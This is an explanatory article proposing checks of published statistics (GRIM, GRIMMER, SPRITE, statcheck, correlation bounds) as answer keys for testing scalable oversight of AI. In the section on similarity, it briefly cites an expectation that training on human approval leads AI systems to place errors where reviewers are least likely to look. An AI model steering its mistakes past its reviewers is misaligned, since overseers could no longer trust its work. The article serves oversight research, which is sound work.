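# Statistical error detection in papers as a testbed for scalable oversight

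## Why published statistics can test oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker AI systems use to supervise AI whose work they could not fully check alone. Measuring how well such a method works requires tasks that are hard to judge but have a known right answer. Statistical errors in published papers are one candidate. A reader can prove some of them from the printed numbers alone, for instance when a table gives an average that no group of that size could produce. Because the proof is a calculation, the answer does not depend on what the authors, reviewers or experimenter believe.

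### An impossible average

In *Low prices and high regret* (*BMC Nutrition*, 2015), Siğirci and Wansink charged some diners $4 and others $8 for the same all-you-can-eat pizza lunch buffet, then asked them to rate statements such as "I ate more than I should have" on a scale from 1 to 9. Their results list ten people who paid $8 and ate three pieces, with an average rating of 3.92 for that statement and 2.25 for "I am physically uncomfortable".

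Ten whole-number ratings cannot average 3.92 or 2.25, because their sum is a whole number and dividing it by ten leaves at most one decimal place. Twelve people could produce both averages (47/12 and 27/12), and a second table in the article lists twelve people in this group. But the column also contains averages of 4.40 and 2.90, which ten people can produce and twelve cannot. Perhaps some diners skipped some questions. Either the heading "n = 10" is wrong for part of the column, or some of the averages are wrong.

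The journal took eight months to accept the manuscript and then printed both numbers. The problem surfaced after the senior author wrote a blog post about how the work had come about, which led three outsiders to examine the articles behind it. Without seeing the data, Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown listed about 150 inconsistencies and other problems in this article and three others that seem to describe the same lunches (*Statistical heartburn*, 2017). An automated checker they also ran found nothing, largely because it does not read tables. The editor retracted the article that September. The authors disagreed, according to Siğirci and Wansink's *Retraction Note* (2017), and their laboratory told Retraction Watch that a reanalysis of the data had supported the original findings (*Another retraction hits high-profile food researcher under fire*, 2017).

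Blaming only the reviewers for published errors would be unfair. In *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, Brewin (2023) considers it unrealistic to expect reviewers and editors to have the time and breadth of knowledge to remove every error.

### The terms in a results table

The pizza article also contains most of the statistical vocabulary a newcomer needs. The sample size, written *n*, is the number of people or measurements behind a result, and the mean is the ordinary average. The standard deviation describes how widely the values spread around the mean. It is calculated by squaring each value's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by *n* − 1 and taking the square root. Siğirci and Wansink print it in brackets, so "2.25 (1.81)" is a mean of 2.25 with a standard deviation of 1.81. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two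 quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1.

A test statistic condenses a comparison into one number. Diners who paid $4 rated their discomfort at 2.56 on average, and those who paid $8 rated theirs at 1.70. The authors report this comparison as *F*(1,84) = 5.36, *p* = 0.02. *F* is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, so a large *F* means the difference is hard to attribute to chance. For two groups, researchers often report *t* instead, and *F* is the square of *t*.

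The figures in brackets are the degrees of freedom, which count the independent pieces of information behind each half of that division. The first is one less than the number of groups compared. The second is the number of people minus the number of group means estimated from them, so the sample size can be calculated from it. Van der Zee and colleagues read the tests as simple comparisons of two or three groups, in which case 84 implies 86 or 87 diners. If the tests used the two-by-three design named in the abstract, which has six group means, 84 implies 90 diners. Neither reading matches the 95 diners reported in the text or the total of 89 from one table's column headings.

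The *p*-value is the probability of a test statistic at least this extreme if there were no real difference. Anyone who has *F* and its degrees of freedom can compute it. Here it is 0.023, which agrees with the printed 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below a threshold, usually 0.05. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, planted an error by adding "p = 0.08", which is above that usual threshold, to a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline".

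### Supervising what one cannot check

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of the models' answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) addresses the case where they can't, and describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) defines the term as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

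Proposed oversight methods include breaking a hard question into easier ones and having two models argue opposite sides before a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises both. They share an idea that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, described in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is that evaluating work should be easier than producing it. The pizza article supports this idea, because checking the average took one division, but also qualifies it, because the reader first had to think of dividing.

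It is hard to establish whether any of these methods works, because they are by definition meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments in which the experimenter knows something that the supervisor does not.

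Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an arrangement called sandwiching. The model sits between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable, and the researchers try to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who barely know French might supervise a translator. The experts supply the standard for the final comparison but don't help the weaker group. Cotra was unsure what happens once no human is better than the model, but guessed that techniques that had worked across many fields and levels of skill would probably keep working.

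Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified trial. They gave contractors either specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story with five minutes to answer, and let them chat with a model that was often wrong. On the exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model at its best 66%, and people with the model 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. The model is long obsolete, but the lessons about the design are more lasting. The researchers had to leave out one participant in each group of five for being too good unaided, because the design requires supervisors who can't already do the task alone. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the group's pooled vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time. Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies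 it to non-experts who direct a model that builds software.

Bowman and colleagues simplified their 2022 trial by replacing the experts with the answer key that came with the questions. A set of papers with provable errors can also supply an answer key, derived by arithmetic. The supervisor, who may be a person, a model or a team, reads a paper with or without a language model's help, and the experimenter scores the result against that key.

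### What the task has to supply

A task for testing oversight needs an answer key that does not depend on the judgement being tested, problems that are hard for the supervisor, enough items to measure performance, and some similarity to the work that will need supervising. Published statistics meet the requirements for an answer key and quantity well, but they meet the difficulty requirement less well and the similarity requirement least well.

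Arithmetic provides a strong answer key because it can settle whether a reported number is possible without a vote by an expert panel. In the pizza table, ten whole numbers cannot average 3.92, because they would have to add up to 39.2. But the key's coverage is narrow. Arithmetic cannot detect a badly designed study whose numbers all agree, and an impossible mean proves that something is wrong without proving what. An experimenter who plants an error knows exactly where and what it is, but planted errors are somewhat artificial.

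The difficulty requirement is harder to meet, because a short program does these sums instantly, and a supervisor who has the program and knows when to run it needs no oversight method. The experimenter therefore has to withhold the program, much as Bowman and colleagues withheld reading time. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested handicaps of this sort, such as less time or fewer facts, as an easy way to make a capable person into a weak supervisor. Without the program, the search is still hard, since a paper may print hundreds of numbers and the contradiction may lie between two tables several pages apart. Most readers of a journal also start out believing its tables, which adds a useful difficulty, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls for researchers to test oversight methods on cases where the judge starts out with the wrong belief.

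Finding errors in a paper is not yet trivial for language models either. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors of various kinds in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information from the paper. The task may not stay this hard. On most of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed answers with the errors marked, the leading models at the time already matched or beat a conservative estimate of expert performance.

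A test needs many errors because small tests are noisy. With 100 independent errors, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way; with ten errors, the margin would be nearly thirty. Psychology papers contain many errors that could be used. Brewin cites studies in which almost a fifth of significance tests were misreported and about 15% of articles drew at least one incorrect statistical conclusion. *The GRIM Test* applied the whole-number argument above to 71 articles and found at least one apparently inconsistent mean in about half of them. However, raw counts can make a test look more precise than it is when the errors are related. The 150 problems in the pizza articles seem to come from one data set, and a reader who has spotted one of them will look for the rest.

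Checking published statistics partly resembles supervising research done by AI, which is some of the work that will need oversight. In both cases, the reviewer has a long technical document with a confident conclusion and evidence that takes effort to compare. Checking such evidence is also a known weak spot. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which AI judges scored below 55% and did worst at verifying evidence. The errors are less alike. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They expect the dangerous mistakes in AI-made safety research to lie in fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. They also expect training on human approval to concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to look, and AI systems to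 make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. An impossible mean in a published paper, by contrast, is a very crisp error, and probably nobody shaped it to get past a reviewer.

Cotra would likely have ruled the task out on similar grounds, since the essay asks for problems where nobody can just write down an algorithm for what they want. That requirement makes sense for research on training a model, but an experimenter testing supervisors needs an algorithm, or something equally firm, to check their answers. The drawback is that success on clear-cut errors is weak evidence about fuzzy ones. Failure is more informative, because a supervisor who misses a contradiction on the page has given little reason for trust where the page does not settle the question.

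### Scoring a supervisor

Two numbers describe how well a supervisor did. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the errors in the answer key that the supervisor found. For the best system in Litvak's test, it was 71%. Precision is the share of the supervisor's flags that point to real errors. If a reviewer raises 142 complaints and 71 of them are right, precision is 50%. Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer who objects to every figure in a paper will detect every wrong one. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the precision of those systems is unknown, and someone acting on their reports could not tell from the published scores how much time they would spend checking false alarms.

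No standard benchmark combines all of this. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that the field had no systematic way to compare oversight methods, and proposed a measure of how far a method favours truth-telling over deception. Engels and colleagues tested oversight with games, including the party game Mafia. Anyone who wants to use published statistics has to assemble the test from separate lines of research. Work on errors in the literature supplies the checks, although most tools perform only one type, as *Kurate* (2026) notes of statcheck, which checks *p*-values. Benchmarks of AI reviewers supply planted errors and detection rates, and experiments with human-AI teams show what happens when a person has to decide whether to believe the AI.

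## Checking whether a mean or standard deviation is possible

The pizza table had to be wrong because ten whole numbers cannot average 3.92, and the same reasoning works for any mean of whole numbers from a small enough group. Nick Brown, one of the three outsiders who examined the pizza articles, had already made it into a procedure with James Heathers in *The GRIM Test*. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means, and granularity is the smallest step by which a mean can change. With 28 people the step is 1/28, or about 0.036, so most two-decimal values are impossible even after rounding.

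### The GRIM test

Brown and Heathers open with an invented experiment in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The mean rating is 5.19. The check runs as follows:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 145 and 146, because whole-number ratings have a whole-number total.
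3. Divide each total by 28, which gives 5.1786 and 5.2143.
4. Round to as many decimals as the article prints: 5.18 and 5.21.
5. Compare these with the printed mean. Neither is 5.19, so no 28 ratings can have that mean.

In practice, checking the nearer total is enough, since the other one gives a mean further from the reported one. The range of the scale doesn't matter, so a mean of 5.19 from 28 people is also impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

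Psychologists often average several questions into one score per person, and the checker must then count answers instead of people. Three questions put to 21 people yield 63 whole-number answers, so the checker multiplies and divides by 63. A mean of 3.77 fails, because 3.77 × 63 = 237.51 and the nearest whole totals, 237 and 238, give 3.76 and 3.78. If the article reports each person's three answers as a sum instead of an average, the right number is still 21. Using the number of people for averaged scores produces false alarms. scrutiny's *GRIM*, a guide to a free package of such checks for the statistics language R, has an example with six means from a three-question scale and 40 people. All six pass if the user enters the correct number of questions, but three fail if the user enters one.

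### How many wrong means it catches

A mean that passes can still be wrong. Two digits after the decimal point can form 100 endings, from .00 to .99, and 28 people can produce only 28 of them. A wrong mean with a random ending therefore has a 72% chance of being impossible. The general formula is

P = 1 − (N × L) / 10^D, or zero if that is negative,

where P is the chance that a random wrong mean fails, N the number of people, L the number of questions averaged and D the number of decimals. Averaging three questions from the same 28 people cuts the chance to 16%. With four questions, N × L is 112 and the test can no longer fail anything. For single questions reported to two decimals, the limit is 100 people.

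That limit is less restrictive than it looks. Experimenters usually report means for each group separately, and a study of 300 people may have groups of 50. For percentages with one decimal, the limit rises to 1,000, because 29.1% is 0.291, a number with three decimals. An article claiming that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with something is wrong, since 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. The test is also more likely to catch an article with several wrong means than an article with one. With 75 people, a random wrong mean passes three times out of four, but Brown and Heathers calculate that six of them all pass only 18% of the time.

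Real mistakes are not random, however. In a sample of up to 50 people, a typing error that changes the last digit of the mean by one always makes it impossible, apart from some rounding cases described below. But a mean correctly calculated from the wrong spreadsheet column will always pass the check if that column has the same number of entries.

The check also needs the size of each group, and articles sometimes give only the total sample size. The scrutiny package includes a case from Bauer and Francis in which 40 people were split into two groups with means of 4.71 and 5.3. A mean of 4.71 is impossible for a group of 20 but possible for a group of 17, 21 or 24, and a few dropouts or an uneven split could easily produce one of those sizes.

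A mean that fails GRIM can therefore go into an answer key as an inconsistency, once N and the type of data are confirmed, but passing on every mean isn't enough to mark a paper as free of errors.

### Rounding

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 7.12 for 16 people. Multiplying the two gives 113.92. The nearest whole number is 114, and 114/16 is exactly 7.125. Most people learn at school to round halves up, which gives 7.13, so a checker who knows only that rule will call 7.12 impossible. But R's standard rounding function rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, which gives 7.12. Brown and Heathers therefore accepted exact halves rounded either way.

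This leniency barely weakens the test at most sample sizes, because exact halves can arise only when the number of answers is a multiple of eight. At 40 answers the test is much weaker. Half of all possible totals fall on an exact half, so 60 of the 100 endings are possible instead of 40. At 80 every ending is possible and the test is useless, although the formula still gives a 20% chance of catching an error. Brown and Heathers illustrate the problem with a total of 297 from 88 people, which they mistakenly say gives a mean of 3.125. It gives 3.375, and the total they needed was 275. GRIM would not have caught this mistake, since 88 people can have a mean of 3.13.

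*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary mainly about misuse of the test, is stricter. In one of its cases, a clinical trial with 40 patients in each group reported mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest possible totals give means of exactly 5.675 and 5.775, so the commentary counts the reported means as "borderline failures" because a final 5 should be rounded up. Brown and Heathers's rule would pass both. Rounding to the even digit would also give 5.68 and 5.78, but cutting off the third decimal would give the reported means.

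Authors can also round twice. In one data set that Brown and Heathers obtained, the statistics program had rounded 8.4448 to 8.445, and the author had then rounded that to 8.45 instead of the correct 8.44. Sixteen people can have a mean of 3.4 to one decimal place but not 3.40 to two, so if an author drops final zeros, the reader can't tell which was meant. The scrutiny software therefore requires users to enter means as text, which keeps the zero.

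An experimenter who wants an indisputable answer key should use only means that are impossible under every rounding rule. The 5.19 in the Kool-Aid example qualifies, because rounding 5.1786 or 5.2143 up, down or to the nearest hundredth never produces it.

### Trying GRIM on published articles

To see how often real articles fail, Brown and Heathers searched three leading psychology journals for articles from 2011 to 2015 containing the word "Likert", the usual agree-or-disagree rating scale. They took up to 100 from each journal, 260 in all, and discarded 189, mostly because the articles had no suitable data or only large groups. Both then checked the remaining 71 independently. In 35, everything they could test was possible, while the other 36 contained at least one apparent inconsistency. They judged that 15 of these had minor problems, with one or two bad numbers that looked like typing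 errors, and that five had moderate problems, with a few inconsistencies that might affect the main results. The remaining 16 had more inconsistencies, and in some of them more than half of the testable figures were impossible.

Brown and Heathers requested the data behind the 21 moderate and serious cases, at first saying only that they wanted to verify the article's claims. For nine articles, they eventually received the data or, in one case, enough detail to settle the matter. All nine contained a reporting error, and eight had inconsistencies of the kind GRIM detects. Brown and Heathers had misread one article, taking an average of several questions for a single question, but it had other errors.

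In six of the nine cases, at least some of the inconsistencies came from a wrong or missing sample size rather than a wrong mean, usually because the authors had excluded participants or were missing some responses. One author had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, so the second group's figures included the first group's mean and standard deviation as if they were two more participants. Two articles needed extensive corrections.

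Nine out of nine is a good result, but the sample is small. If only 72% of such articles contained an error, nine chosen at random would still all contain one about 5% of the time. The nine were also not a random sample, since data were requested only for the worse cases, and authors who share their data may differ from those who refuse. Brown and Heathers did not check the data behind the 35 articles that passed, so the study gives no estimate of how many errors GRIM misses. They also altered details to keep the nine articles anonymous, so nobody can simply reuse them as test items.

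### Standard deviations

*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended the idea to standard deviations. Anaya, another of the pizza critics, had a computer list the variances (squared standard deviations) that sets of whole numbers can have. For each sample size from five upwards, the decimals repeated in a fixed pattern, and each variance was possible only with certain means. With five people, for instance, a variance of zero requires a whole-number mean, because everyone must have given the same answer. Anaya stored the patterns for up to 99 people and compared reported figures with them, but could not explain how to predict the patterns.

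A simpler method needs no stored patterns. scrutiny's *GRIMMER* credits it to Allard, who published it in 2018. Let S be the total of the answers and Q the total of their squares. The definition of the standard deviation (SD) can be rearranged into

Q = (N − 1) × SD² + S²/N.

The article reports N and SD, and the GRIM test has already produced S. Q must be a whole number because it is a sum of squared whole numbers. It must also be odd if S is odd and even if S is even, because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even.

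If ten people's answers have a mean of 3.10, they add up to 31, and S²/N is 961/10, or 96.1. A printed SD of 1.00 could have been rounded from anything between 0.995 and 1.005, so the checker calculates Q at both ends of that range.

| Printed SD | Range of Q | Whole number in the range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 105.01 to 105.19 | none | impossible |
| 0.94 | 103.97 to 104.14 | 104, even although S is odd | impossible |
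| 0.99 | 104.83 to 105.01 | 105, odd like S | possible |

Only 18 of the 201 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 2.00 are possible for these ten people. Without the odd-or-even rule, 36 would be possible.

As with GRIM, the test weakens as samples grow. Neighbouring possible values of the SD lie roughly 1/((N − 1) × SD) apart, which is 0.11 for ten people and an SD of 1. For 28 people and an SD of 1.34, as in the Kool-Aid example, the gap is less than 0.03. Once it shrinks to 0.01, the test can no longer tell possible from impossible values reported to two decimals. The test also weakens as the SD grows, whereas the size of the mean does not affect GRIM.

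The pizza table's entry "2.25 (1.81)" has a possible mean but an impossible SD if it describes twelve people, the number in the article's other table. Their answers would add up to 27, and an SD of 1.81 would put Q between 96.59 and 96.99. The nearest valid Q, 97, gives an SD of 1.8153, which rounds to 1.82. Perhaps someone cut off the decimals instead of rounding them.

Software for these checks can have bugs. In scrutiny's *grimmer map seq*, the package's maintainer warned that a bug in the third GRIMMER test (the odd-or-even test) could cause it to flag possible values as impossible. Anyone who builds an answer key with such a tool should recheck any failures of that test by hand, which takes a minute or two each.

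### Yes-or-no data and reconstructed samples

For yes-or-no questions the check becomes much stronger. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, lists it as DEBIT, the Descriptive Binary data Inconsistency Test, and names Heathers as its developer. Researchers usually code yes as 1 and no as 0. Both numbers equal their own squares, so Q is the same as S, and the mean, *p*, is the share of people who answered yes. Putting this into the formula above leaves

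SD = √( N/(N − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*) ).

When answers are yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, the mean and sample size determine the standard deviation (SD), apart from rounding. If seven people out of 20 say yes, the mean is 0.35 and the SD has to be 0.49. The test also works for large samples. With 500 people and a mean of 0.30, the SD must be 0.46 to two decimal places. If a paper reports only the percentage, there is no SD to check.

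GRIMMER doesn't check the ends of the scale, so it passes some impossible results. Suppose ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a paper reports a mean of 1.10 and an SD of 0.57. These values pass because the answers could sum to 11 and their squares to 15, as they do for one 0, seven 1s and two 2s. But 0 isn't on the scale. The only ten answers on the scale that sum to 11 are nine 1s and a 2, and their SD is 0.32.

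One way to catch this is to try to rebuild the data. Heathers, Anaya, van der Zee and Brown posted a method for this, SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques), as a PeerJ preprint in 2018. Enago's *Here's How You Can Identify Errors in Your Research Data* explains that it recreates potential data sets from basic summary statistics. The program starts with a set of answers that has the reported mean, then repeatedly moves one answer up a point and another down a point. Each move keeps the mean the same but may change the SD, and the program continues until the SD also matches.

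Ignoring order, only four sets of answers from the ten people give a mean of 3.10 and an SD of 0.99. One is five 4s, four 2s and a 3, and another is a 5, a 4, a 1 and seven 3s. If the summary is right, the true data must be one of the four, so a reader can check other claims against them. If the article also reported that two people chose 5, it would contain an error, because none of the four sets has more than one 5.

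The number of samples that match the reported statistics grows quickly with sample size, and SPRITE usually finds only some of them. If it finds none, that suggests but does not prove that none exist. CLOSURE, a newer method featured in the talk *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, lists every matching sample, so an empty list is proof. This makes CLOSURE the better basis for an answer key.

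### Impossible *p*-values from ranks

Heathers and Grimes applied similar reasoning to *p*-values in 2026 with a tool called GRIM-U. They developed it for the Medical Evidence Project, which looks for unreliable articles that influence medical recommendations. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications*, the tool detects inconsistencies in Mann–Whitney U tests, which compare two groups using only the ranks of their pooled measurements. GRIM-U presumably relies on the fact that a given number of measurements can be in only so many orders, which the software manual *Combine discrete p values (in Python)* points out. The test can therefore produce only certain *p*-values.

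With three animals in each group and no ties, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the groups. In the two most extreme, one group has the three highest ranks and the other has the three lowest. If there is no real difference between the groups, one of these two occurs with probability 2/20, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 0.10. An article that reports *p* = 0.03 from an exact test on these ranks must contain an error.

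The project has used GRIM-U on a short article about a surgical device. Retraction Watch's *U.K. surgeon and inventor’s endeavors include unreproducible data and guaranteed publications* reported that the device had apparently been tried on only six rats and that the data were internally inconsistent.

However, a checker has to know which method produced the *p*-value. Many programs can replace the exact count of orders with an approximation based on the normal curve. For three animals against three, with the groups completely separated, the approximation gives 0.0495 without the usual correction for small samples and 0.081 with it, while the exact test gives 0.10. The same six measurements can be significant or not depending on a software setting. A *p*-value that is impossible for the exact test may therefore be an accurate report of the approximate one.

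## Recomputing p-values and testing sets of correlations

The tests that psychologists use most are easier to check than rank tests, because articles usually report everything needed to recompute *p*. In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, a podcast interview from the Association for Psychological Science, the methodologist Michèle Nuijten compares a failed check to reading that 2 plus 4 equals 5. Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp wrote statcheck, a free program that runs the check on whole articles.

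### How statcheck works

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Convert the article from PDF or HTML to plain text.
2. Search the text for results in the notation of the American Psychological Association, which gives the test statistic, its degrees of freedom and *p* in a fixed order, as in "*t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .04".
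3. Compute *p* from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. Compare this with the printed *p*, allowing for rounding.

For a *t*-test, the degrees of freedom determine a bell-shaped curve that shows how *t* would vary from sample to sample if there were no real difference. The *p*-value is the area under the curve beyond the observed *t* in both directions:

*p* = 2 × P(T > |*t*|),

where T follows that curve. With 28 degrees of freedom, *t* has to exceed about 2.05 for *p* to drop below .05.

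The first three results below are invented. The fourth is an example from *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023). The fifth is from a real article that *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* (Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues, 2014) quotes without naming.

| Printed result | Recomputed *p* | Verdict |
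|---|---|---|
| *t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .04 | .036 | consistent |
| *t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .01 | .036 | inconsistency |
| *t*(28) = 1.90, *p* = .04 | .068 | decision error |
| *F*(1, 78) = 9.10, *p* < .001 | .0035 | inconsistency |
| *F*(1, 20) = 0.54, *p* < .03 | .47 | decision error |

In the second row, the printed *p* is wrong for that *t*, but .01 and .036 are both below .05, so the result stays significant. In the third row, the printed value is significant and the recomputed one is not, so the error is a decision error.

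These items also differ in difficulty. Anyone who remembers that *t* usually has to exceed 2 to be significant can catch the third without a computer, and an experienced reader knows that an *F* below 1 is never significant in a comparison like the fifth. Telling a *p*-value of .036 from one of .01 takes software or a printed table.

Rounding matters most when an article reports few decimals. For example, statcheck accepts "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05", although a *t* of exactly 2.0 gives *p* = .055. The reported 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and a *t* of 2.05 gives *p* = .0498.

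Researchers who predict the direction of a difference sometimes count only one end of the curve, which halves *p*. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article and the halved value fits, statcheck passes the result. Neither of the wrong *t*-tests in the table would pass this way, because their halved values round to .02 and .03. But "*t*(28) = 1.90, *p* = .03" would pass in any article that used the word "directional", even about something else.

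The program also follows two conventions. It counts "*p* = .05" as significant, because authors treated it that way in 94% of the 236 cases that Nuijten and colleagues looked up. It also marks every "*p* = .000" as inconsistent, since a *p*-value can't be exactly zero. But statistics programs commonly print .000 for any very small value, and a reviewer who ignores such cases has missed very little, so an experimenter may prefer to leave them out of an answer key.

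The program also misses many results. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier hand check of 49 articles, it detected 67.5% of the results. Most of those it missed had an extra number between the test statistic and *p*, or were in tables, where the degrees of freedom are often in the caption. Critics also dispute how far to trust its flags, and *statcheck is flawed by design* (2024) rejects it as a checking tool altogether.

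A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* (Van Aert, Nuijten and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of *t*(28) = 2.2 with *p* = .063, where the recomputed *p* is .036. Someone may have swapped two digits of *p*, or *p* may be right and *t* should be 1.9.

### How often published *p*-values fail

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. It extracted 258,105 *p*-values from the 16,695 articles whose results it could read. Half of these articles contained at least one inconsistency, and one in eight contained at least one decision error.

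*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger, 2025), the newest large count, covered thirteen linguistics journals from 2000 to 2023 and found almost the same rate. Rates vary more in smaller samples. Veldkamp and colleagues found higher rates in psychology articles from 2012, while Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, found lower ones in meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

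| Material | Articles with readable results | With an inconsistency | With a decision error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 1985–2013 | 16,695 | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| Psychology, 2012 | 430 | 63% | 20% |
| Meta-analyses in the social sciences | 87 | 39.1% | 8% |
| Linguistics, 2000–2023 | 6,268 | 49% | 12% |

The rates are much lower when counted by *p*-value. In the large psychology sample, 9.7% of *p*-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision errors, compared with 12.6% and 1.5% in linguistics. The share of articles with an error depends partly on how many tests each article reports. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest rates of inconsistency per *p*-value but the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, because its articles contained 23 readable results on average.

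A single misunderstanding can also produce many failures. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles, after setting aside one article in which all 15 tests of a certain kind had failed. One of those tests was reported as χ²(120) = 9.8, *p* = .002, but the recomputed *p* is 1. (χ², or chi-squared, is a test statistic for counts.) With one degree of freedom instead of 120, the *p*-value is .002, as printed. The authors had probably reported the number of participants as the degrees of freedom.

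Errors cluster in some papers even without such extreme cases. Research assistants working for van Aert and colleagues copied 40,633 statistics of six kinds, including percentages and *p*-values, by hand from 1,066 medical and biological preprints (papers posted before peer review). They found that 9.2% of the statistics were inconsistent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rate was about 5% in a typical preprint and about 18% in one that was a standard deviation worse. As with the pizza articles, a raw count of errors would overstate the evidence.

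The same project shows the risk of compiling an answer key by hand, even when trained assistants are doing a simple job. The first comparison flagged 4,396 statistics, but when the team went back to the preprints, it found that 646 of the flags, about one in seven, were its own mistakes. In 441 of those cases, somebody had extracted the numbers incorrectly.

Decision errors are the more valuable test items because they can change what an article concludes. Etemady and Roettger looked up 164 of them to see how often this happens. In nine cases, they couldn't tell how the authors had interpreted the result. In 132 of the other 155, the text followed the wrong *p*-value, for instance by claiming a difference between two groups that the test did not support. A supervisor who misses one of these lets through a faulty argument. In the remaining 23, the text agreed with the recomputed value, so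 the printed *p* was probably just a typing error.

In psychology, decision errors were also more common among *p*-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues suggest that some authors may round down on purpose, that others may not double-check a result they like, or that journals may publish more of the mistakes that produce significance. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

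Such errors may be getting rarer in new articles. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that had started running statcheck on submissions with two similar journals that hadn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals that used it.

### Correlations in tables

Articles usually print correlations in tables, where statcheck rarely finds them. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (Böschen, 2026) presents software that reads tables and recomputes the *p*-values in them. Authors often mark significant correlations with asterisks instead of printing *p*, so the program uses the notes under the table to interpret the asterisks. If some correlations have asterisks, it can treat the others as reported to be nonsignificant.

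To check a correlation *r* from N people, one converts it to a *t* with N − 2 degrees of freedom:

*t* = *r* × √(N − 2) / √(1 − *r*²).

Suppose a table from a study of 50 people lists a correlation of .30 without an asterisk. The formula gives *t*(48) = 2.18 and *p* = .034, so the missing asterisk looks like a decision error. But if only 40 people answered both questions, *t*(38) is 1.94, *p* is .060 and the table is correct. Böschen warns that the program's estimate of the degrees of freedom is too high in such cases.

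Other checks on a correlation table need neither *p*-values nor sample sizes. The simplest is to look for values above 1 or below −1. The checker only has to confirm that the number is a correlation, since some regression coefficients look similar and can exceed 1.

### The limits two correlations set on a third

If two variables both follow a third one closely, they can't be unrelated to each other. Write *r*₁₂ for the correlation between variables 1 and 2, and so on. Once *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are known, *r*₁₂ must lie between the two values of

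*r*₁₃*r*₂₃ ± √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)).

The formula has a geometric explanation. If we draw each variable as an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of .90 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees. If variables 1 and 2 are each 25.8 degrees from variable 3, they can be at most 51.7 degrees apart, so their correlation must be at least the cosine of 51.7 degrees, which is .62.

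The formula gives the same answer. With *r*₁₃ = *r*₂₃ = .90, the product is .81 and the square root is .19, so *r*₁₂ must be between .62 and 1, and a reported value of .40 is impossible.

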